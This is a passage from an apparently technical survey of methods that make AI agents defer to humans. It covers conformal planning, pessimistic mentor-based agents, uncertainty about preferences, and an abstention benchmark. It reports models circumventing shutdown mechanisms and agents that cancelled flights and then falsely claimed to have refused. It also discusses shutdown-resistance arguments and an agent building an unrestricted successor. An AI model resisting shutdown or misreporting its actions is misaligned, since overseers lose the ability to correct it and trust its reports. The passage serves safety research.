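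An agent's actions also change its later inputs. If it books the wrong appointment, its next input is a calendar unlike any in the calibration data, so the steps of a run are not exchangeable. Adjusting the threshold online can keep the average miss rate near a target such as one in ten, but that average counts every miss equally, even one that leads to an irreversible action such as removing the wrong mole.

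### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, to their knowledge the first conformal method for planning with a language model. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The robot works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
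2. The model receives the five options as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor substitute because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.
3. The prediction set contains every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂, as under LAC.
4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

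If the person always answers correctly, the robot's plan fails only when the prediction set omits the right action, so the plan's success rate is at least the set's coverage. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and wanted the success target to hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. For an 85% target, this means setting α to about 0.11 instead of 0.15.

For tasks with several steps, the method treats the whole sequence as one calibration case. The sequence's score is the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, so confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 give a score of 0.35. The threshold computed from these scores applies at every step of a new run. Every step's prediction set contains the right action exactly when the run's lowest confidence in a right action reaches the threshold, so the usual rank argument applies to whole runs instead of single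 steps.

This also deals with the problem that actions change later inputs. In the calibration sequences, every earlier action was correct. A new run matches them as long as its prediction sets contain the right action and the person answers correctly. After the first miss, the run counts as a failure anyway, so its later inputs don't need to match. The drawback is more requests for help in long tasks. With ten independent and equally hard steps, 90% success for the run requires about 99% coverage at each step.

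The table shows results with real robots. In one test, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, which the model knew only in part. In the other, a mobile robot did one-step tasks in an office kitchen. The comparison rule adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities add up to a set threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold so that the rule gave about as many correct plans as KnowNo.

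| Test | Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Fixed total probability | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Fixed total probability | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans while making fewer requests for help than the other rule, but it still asked at least once in 92% of food-sorting runs. The chance of at least one request grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of at least one error does. If each of three independent steps has a 58% chance of a request, the chance of at least one is 93%.

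In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks against a target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can then grip the bowl. It also holds only if the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. A worse model needs more human help but does not lower the success rate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, 87% of plans were still correct, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

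The assumption that the human answers faithfully matters more as the number of requests grows. If each run had three steps, the food-sorting robot asked for help about 1.7 times per run. At that rate, a person who answered 5% of requests wrongly could spoil up to 9% of runs, and the guarantee does not account for these errors.

### Later conformal methods for agents

*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the share of steps that need a person's help by fine-tuning the language model directly for that goal. The conformal procedure applied afterwards is unchanged. The paper reports substantially fewer requests for help than with earlier training methods. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other work that separates uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by difficulty. This distinction is useful because the person who gave an unclear instruction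 can clarify it, but may be no better than the robot at a hard task.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that search documents and call software tools. It treats each complete run, from the instruction to the final answer, as one case. A developer collects past runs, scores their failures, and uses them to set a rule for when the agent should continue, search again, use a safer tool, stop or hand over to a human. The old runs may no longer describe the agent after its tools or users change.

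Any such rule also needs a score that ranks runs well, and most scores for language models come from work on single answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested three kinds of score on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. One kind used the probabilities of the words in each action, another compared repeated runs of the same task, and the third had the model rate its own run. They describe the transfer to whole runs as "often useful but uneven", and recommend retesting each score on whole runs.

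### Planning for the worst with a mentor

Conformal methods need past runs that resemble new ones. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider an agent in an environment where the same situation may never recur. The agent starts with a prior over world-models (hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions) and updates it by Bayes' rule. It can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person or a program known to be safe.

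The agent ranks world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. Suppose there are four models and two plans:

| World-model | Posterior probability | Reward from plan A | Reward from plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
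| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose plan A, which has an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for B. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first three models and chooses plan B, whose worst reward is 0.5. With β = 0.85, it keeps only two models and chooses A.

The agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posterior, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.7 and the agent's worst case is 0.5. If the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter suggest, it will be below the gap of 0.2, and the agent will defer, 10% of the time. The agent always defers when its worst-case reward is zero.

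The planning rule is equivalent to Γ-maximin. A weighted average of world-models gives the same weighted average of their rewards, so the worst case over the chosen models is also the worst case over the credal set of all their weighted averages. But the agent chooses those models by posterior probability. With β = 0.95, it ignores model 4 however bad that model's outcomes are, whereas the imprecise Dirichlet model keeps every prior in its set whatever the data.

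Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers need not specify the event. For any event of limited complexity, some world-models fit the past equally well but predict no reward after it occurs. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps such a model, so every plan that causes the event looks worthless.

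These results require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses. This is plausible only if the set of hypotheses is enormous, which makes the calculation intractable.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from a single Bayesian average in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long series of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, under its prior, a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower.

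If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1), so with L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the agent to ask a mentor for help. Like Chow's rule, the agent compares a probability with a threshold that depends on the losses.

At step t, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), so that it can learn from what the mentor does. These periods of mentor control slowly grow longer. Under this schedule, Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem guarantees that the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, except on a share of steps that shrinks to zero.

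That share can shrink very slowly. A mentor's turn has length ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. With γ = 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 26% around step one billion.

The safety theorem applies to any event that a short computer program can recognise. The prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and more to those that take fewer bits to describe. It therefore includes environments that behave like the real one until the event occurs and give a reward of −L from then on. Past observations can't rule these environments out, because they fit those observations as well as the real one does. If the program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor has.

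Each extra bit in the description doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L above 10³⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the expected number of handovers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This bound is finite but proportional to L, so for a 100-bit event it would allow a mentor to control the agent for longer than anyone could wait.

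The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks might approximate it. The safety guarantee depends on how the mentors behave, since it permits anything a mentor has done first. It blocks new actions even when they are harmless, so the agent may never do something useful that its mentors can't. And if the agent built a successor without these restrictions, a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

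### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the prior over worlds with a measure of distance between inputs. At each step, the agent's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps leaves a 37% chance. The agent never observes these probabilities, and when it asks a mentor for help, it learns only what the mentor would do.

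They first prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. For example, suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. A wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the agent takes a million steps but asks about only a few of the sections, it has to guess in the rest. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 4 in a million, even though the mentor never makes a mistake.

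The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and updates the weights when it asks for help. At each step it picks a policy according to these weights. It takes the policy's action only if the mentor took the same action for a past input close enough to the current one, and otherwise asks for help. The key assumption is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each one.

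If the settings are chosen to suit the planned number of steps, T, both the agent's total extra risk over the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero as T grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that share is T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. For a million steps, this gives 10% with one dimension and 72% with ten.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards. In their example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which without help. Under some earlier theories, the agent would count as successful even after the wrong choice, because it is judged only on what it does afterward. Plaut and colleagues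 instead compare its rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the start.

By this standard, the average shortfall per step approaches zero, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to about T^(−1/(2n + 2)). Over a million steps, that share is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce these figures.

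The method needs no prior over worlds, but the agent must measure similarity perfectly. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't exist. Two photographs may look alike to a person even when a small difference between them changes the diagnosis. The algorithm also needs a known list of policies that the mentor might be following, and the calculations on that list require a lot of computation.

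### Uncertainty about what people want

The agents above defer because they don't know how the world works, but an assistant may also be unsure what its user wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistant that has an alternative to what its user already intends to do. The assistant can carry out its plan, do nothing, or defer, in which case the user either allows the plan or switches the assistant off.

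A perfectly rational person would allow the plan exactly when it is an improvement, so deferring could never do worse than acting. But real people make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. Let D be the plan's value to the person minus the alternative's. In one of the paper's models, the person allows the plan with probability Φ(D/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how erratic the person is.

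Suppose σ = 1. If the assistant is certain that D = 1, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth only 0.76, because the person would wrongly refuse 24% of the time. If D is instead equally likely to be 3 or −2, acting is worth 0.5 on average and deferring is worth about 1.40, because the person would usually allow the good plan and stop the bad one. An assistant that treats its best guess of a person's wishes as certain therefore has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the assistant must model its uncertainty about those wishes to stay under such a person's control.

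The usual way of collecting preferences can undermine this. Developers training a language model often show a person two answers and require a choice. But a person who can't rank them, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate, may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The assistant mistakes this for erratic behaviour, so its estimate of σ rises and deferring looks less worthwhile.

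Benavoli and colleagues argue that the assistant must be able to represent incomplete preferences, in which neither of two options is better but they are not equally good. They model these preferences with several utility functions at once, such as one for kindness and one for accuracy. The assistant can then choose by maximality or E-admissibility, applied to a set of utility functions instead of a set of probability distributions.

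An agent may also interfere with its own shutdown. Elliott Thornley proved that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A fixed reward for shutting down does not solve the problem. If the reward is 10, the agent will resist shutdown during a task worth 11 and seek it during a task worth 9.

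Thornley's results assume complete preferences, which leaves open the possibility of an agent that has no preference between shutting down early and late. Benavoli and colleagues instead make the value of shutting down depend on the person's instruction, and give that instruction absolute priority over the task. No amount of task value can then outweigh an order to shut down, but the agent still ranks its options normally when there is no such order. They concede that this priority is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

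Existing language models do not reliably behave this way. The paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message, even though the developer's instructions are supposed to take precedence.

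### How often language-model agents stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should during ordinary office and household tasks. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing recipient, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

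The 17 models, all available by May 2026, passed 45.7% of pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. Models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs correct) and worst with conflicting evidence (28%). They were no more careful with actions that change something, such as sending money, than with requests for information. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the task, the agent had received that reason in a tool's output, so better information would not have prevented most of these errors.

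In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents acted first and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another 17.8%, agents stopped without explaining why. This does no direct harm, but it gives a person no signal to step in.

Of the formal guarantees, only those from conformal prediction and other calibration-based methods can currently be extended to such agents. These methods make no assumptions about the inside of the model, so a company can record complete runs, have people mark the errors and set a threshold on a score. New runs must still resemble the recorded ones, and the company must be able to calculate the score before the first irreversible action, such as cancelling a flight. The theorems about mentors do not apply to these agents, which neither compute a posterior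 over all possible worlds nor have a perfect measure of similarity.

Calibration also requires many runs when the error is rare. To show with 90% confidence that at most one unsupervised run in 1,000 ends in an irreversible mistake, a company needs at least 2,302 independent runs with no such mistake.
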